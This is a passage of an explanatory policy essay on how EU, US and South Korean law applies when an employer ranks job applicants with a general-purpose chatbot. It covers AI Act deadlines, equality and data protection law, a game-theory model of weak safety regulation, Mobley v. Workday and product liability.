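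The directives make this a little easier. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information.

A firm that wants to check its own rankings for bias needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, but data protection law restricts the use of information on ethnicity or health. The 2026 amendments widened the legal basis for using such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

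### Which duties apply now

In December 2026, the rules that protect the 200 applicants are almost entirely the older ones:

| Duty | Who owes it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| No direct or indirect discrimination | The firm | In force for two decades or more |
| Data protection, including limits on automated decisions | Mainly the firm | In force since May 2018 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | The model's provider | In force since August 2025 |
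| Assessing and documenting a high-risk system | The chatbot's provider, or the firm if it takes over that role under Article 25 | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight, logs and notice to applicants under Article 26 | The firm, as deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 | Public bodies and a few others | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation under Article 86 | The firm, as deployer | Formally since August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

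The last row reflects an oddity in the amendments, which postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not the right to an explanation of decisions made with such systems. An applicant could argue that she already has this right, but a court would more likely say that no system is legally high-risk yet.

Some applicants may wait much longer, because the exemption for unchanged systems already on the market before December 2027 covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. If the firm uses an older tool whose design stays the same, it seems to have no Article 26 duties either. Two applicants rejected on the same day in 2029 could have different rights because one employer's software was older.

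### Changing one fact at a time

All of the following variations take place after December 2027, with a chatbot that the high-risk rules could reach.

Suppose the chatbot's terms and advertising consistently forbid hiring use, and the manager ranks the applicants with it anyway. The chatbot company is then not the provider of a high-risk system, but the firm might be, depending on how a court describes what she did. If she changed the chatbot's purpose, the firm becomes a provider with duties it can't perform. If she only misused the product, there is no high-risk system for the firm to deploy, so the 200 applicants have no right under the Act to be told about the ranking or to have it explained.

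Each reading has some support in the text. The provider states the intended purpose, but Article 25 expressly says that deployers can change it. A sensible line would be to treat the firm as a provider if it organises the use, for example by saving the prompt as a template for every vacancy, and to treat a single afternoon's ranking as misuse. That would leave the one-off ranking to data protection and equality law, which apply in full on either reading.

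Suppose instead that the manager asks only for a two-line summary of each CV. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes a firm a provider, and worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of general chatbots into providers. If the manager reads each CV and uses the summary as a reminder, the chatbot has little influence, and the responsibility is mostly hers. If she reads only the summaries, a line such as "three-year career gap" can get an applicant rejected as surely as a low rank, and it will tend to affect more women than men. The Act's exception for preparatory tasks shouldn't cover this second case. Article 22 of the GDPR is less likely to apply, since she weighs up every applicant, but equality law treats a biased summary much like a biased ranking.

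In the last variation, the firm forbids staff to use chatbots for hiring, but a recruiter pastes the CVs into one through a personal account. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", and the firm never authorised this use. The recruiter was acting for work rather than privately, so the recruiter might be the deployer, with a personal duty to keep logs and organise human oversight. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this. If the firm knew and did nothing, a court would probably treat the firm as the deployer.

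The older laws deal with the recruiter better. The firm remains responsible for the applicants' data, and it may have to report the disclosure to the data protection authority as a breach. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the Court of Justice held that an organisation can't avoid paying damages just by showing that somebody under its authority disobeyed instructions. An applicant can also bring a discrimination claim against the firm, because the rejections went out in its name.

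### How one layer can weaken another

A rule on one layer can reduce the effort that companies put into another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a game between a general developer, which builds a model, and a specialist company, which turns it into a product such as a hiring tool.

The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer brings the technology to a safety level of β₀, and the specialist raises it to β₁. Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are

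developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. The squares mean that each extra unit of safety costs more than the previous one.

In this example, r = 2, costs are 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next bit costs more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.5, which brings the product's safety to 1.0.

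Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.8. This looks harmless, since the product is already safer than that. But the developer now knows that if it does nothing, the specialist will have to reach 0.8 alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.80 because it has no costs, and the product's safety falls to 0.8. The table gives the results for this rule and two stricter ones:

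| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from the specialist | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 from the specialist | 0.10 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the specialist | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone makes the product safer, but the developer does just enough to stop the specialist from quitting and takes all the profit. Minimums for both companies achieve the same safety and leave both better off than no rule. Without a rule, both do too little because each pays for all of its own effort and receives only half the benefit. The two minimums commit them to doing more.

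These figures hold the revenue split fixed, whereas in the full game the companies bargain over it. Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules on specialists alone can backfire in a wide range of settings, as long as, without regulation, the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. They also simulate a version in which companies choose performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone lowered the safety of two of the three products.

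The game reduces safety to a single number, and a specialist in it can always make up for what the developer didn't do. In practice, a company that builds a hiring tool can test its rankings for bias, but it can't do much about a model that deceives its users. The game also has a regulator that enforces the minimum perfectly and a developer with no reputation to protect, and it leaves out the employer.

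In the simple version of the game, the developer invests in safety without being forced to because safer products earn more money. But employers can't easily see whether a hiring tool ranks women fairly, so they may not pay extra for one that does. If developers are spending nothing on fairness now, a weak rule can't make them spend less. The game is therefore a stronger warning about kinds of safety that customers notice, such as reliability.

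The EU puts duties on both model providers and specialists, which seems to be the arrangement Laufer and colleagues recommend. For hiring bias, though, the EU's approach is closer to a rule on specialists alone, because the duties on model providers mostly concern other dangers. How weak that rule is will depend largely on unfinished technical standards.

### Liability as a backstop

The leading American case on hiring software is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and that every employer rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

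Workday argued that it only supplied software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software company can be liable as the employers' agent if they hand it the job of screening applicants. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the claims about unequal effects go ahead. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the relevant period. The company denies that its software discriminates, and neither ruling decided whether it does.

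Mobley's approach deals with the problem of proof in the manager's example, because 200 applicants are too few to show much, but a vendor's records can cover millions. The approach would be harder to use against a chatbot company. Workday sells a product for screening applicants, while a general chatbot company whose terms forbid use in hiring hasn't agreed to screen applicants for anyone. A company that advertised its chatbot to recruiters would be in a weaker position.

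The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim for harm from defective software without proving that its maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the directive among the laws that providers of AI agents face alongside the AI Act. It is nearly useless to a rejected applicant because it compensates only for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. Under its preamble, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness could claim for it, but would have to link it to a defect in the chatbot.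 To claim for the lost chance of a job, the applicant has to rely on equality and data protection law, usually against the employer.

A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped more. It would have let courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm, and order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

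### Both layers in one law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a compute threshold with a list of sensitive uses. Developers of the most advanced systems, trained with at least 10^26 operations, must assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life. Separate duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that make important judgments about people, and the act names hiring and loan decisions as examples. Companies that offer such systems must manage risks, arrange human oversight, protect users and be able to explain results as far as technically possible.

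This resembles the EU's approach, with a higher compute threshold and much smaller penalties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year. The bigger difference for the manager is that the duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. Someone who merely receives such a service is a "user". If her firm were in Seoul, it would probably be a user, and the act would not require anyone there to oversee the ranking. The chatbot company might have to oversee it if its chatbot counted as high-impact, but whether a general chatbot does is as doubtful as it is under the EU's rules.

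Google proposed a different pair of layers for the United States in a June 2026 white paper. Walker (2026), the company's president of global affairs, calls it a middle way between too much regulation and none. For the most advanced models, an independent organisation with industry backing and federal oversight would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. For widely used applications, the government would rely on existing laws and update them where necessary, for example on child safety, copyright and changes in the workforce.

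The upper layer would be more demanding than California's SB 53 in one respect, because someone other than the developer would write the standard. But developers, including Google, could decline the audit, so in the terms of the game, the minimum wouldn't commit them to anything.

The lower layer has no list of high-risk uses. If the manager's firm were in a state without its own AI law, nobody would have to test the chatbot for bias, tell the 200 applicants about it or explain a rejection. The applicants could still sue under discrimination law, as Mobley is doing. He took more than two years to get from his first complaint to permission to notify other applicants, even with the advantage of having applied for over 100 jobs through the same software.
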